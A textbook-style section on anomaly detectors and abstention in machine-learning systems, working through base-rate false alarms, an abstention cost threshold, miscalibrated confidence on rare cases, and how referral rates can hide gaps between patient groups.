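### Alarms and abstention

Anomaly detection can serve as a fallback for conditions that a system's developers did not foresee. It learns what ordinary inputs look like and flags those that differ, so it needs no examples of the danger. *Artificial intelligence (AI) capable of identifying uncommon gastrointestinal pathologies* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study in which Dippel and colleagues tried this on biopsies from the digestive tract. The best detector found unfamiliar kinds of cancer with high accuracy but missed some subtle tissue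 changes.

A detector that flags unusual inputs can still miss dangerous ones. It may flag a safe ramp because it is brightly painted and pass an icy one that looks dry. Its miss rate is also hard to measure, because that requires a test set of rare cases.

When dangerous conditions are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a wheel-grip detector flags 95% of icy ramps and 1% of the others. In a million runs, 1,000 of them on icy ramps, it gives 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 9% of alarms are correct. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the robot does after an alarm. The table uses the losses from the first ramp example, in which a fall takes 500 minutes.

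| Response to an alarm | Minutes saved on icy ramps | Minutes lost to false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl down the ramp | 470,250 | 9,990 |
| Stop and wait for staff (30 minutes in total) | 446,500 | 288,700 |

Crawling disrupts so little that the false alarms hardly matter. Waiting for staff is still worthwhile here, but it wouldn't be if the detector flagged more than about 1.5% of ordinary ramps. The table also leaves out the possibility that staff who attend ten false alarms for every real one may stop taking alarms seriously.

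Abstention means declining to answer and passing the case to a person or a safer procedure. If $c$ is the probability that the model's answer is right, abstaining is the better choice when

$$(1-c) \times \text{cost of an error} > \text{cost of abstaining}.$$

If a wrong diagnosis is 50 times as bad as a referral to a specialist, the model should refer every case in which $c$ is below 98%.

Abstaining below a confidence threshold works only if the model's confidence is accurate on rare cases, where it is often least reliable. The camera network that had learned only the ratio of 60 dry ramps to each icy one gave "dry" a probability of 98.4% on every photograph, so with a threshold of 98% it would never abstain, even when the ramp was icy.

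Abstention can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose a diagnostic system refers 1% of patients in a common group and 40% in a rare group to a specialist, and diagnoses the rest of each group with 97% accuracy. Its measured accuracy is the same for both groups, but patients in the rare group are 40 times as likely to have to wait for a specialist. Hospitals can see this only if they record how often the system abstains for each group.
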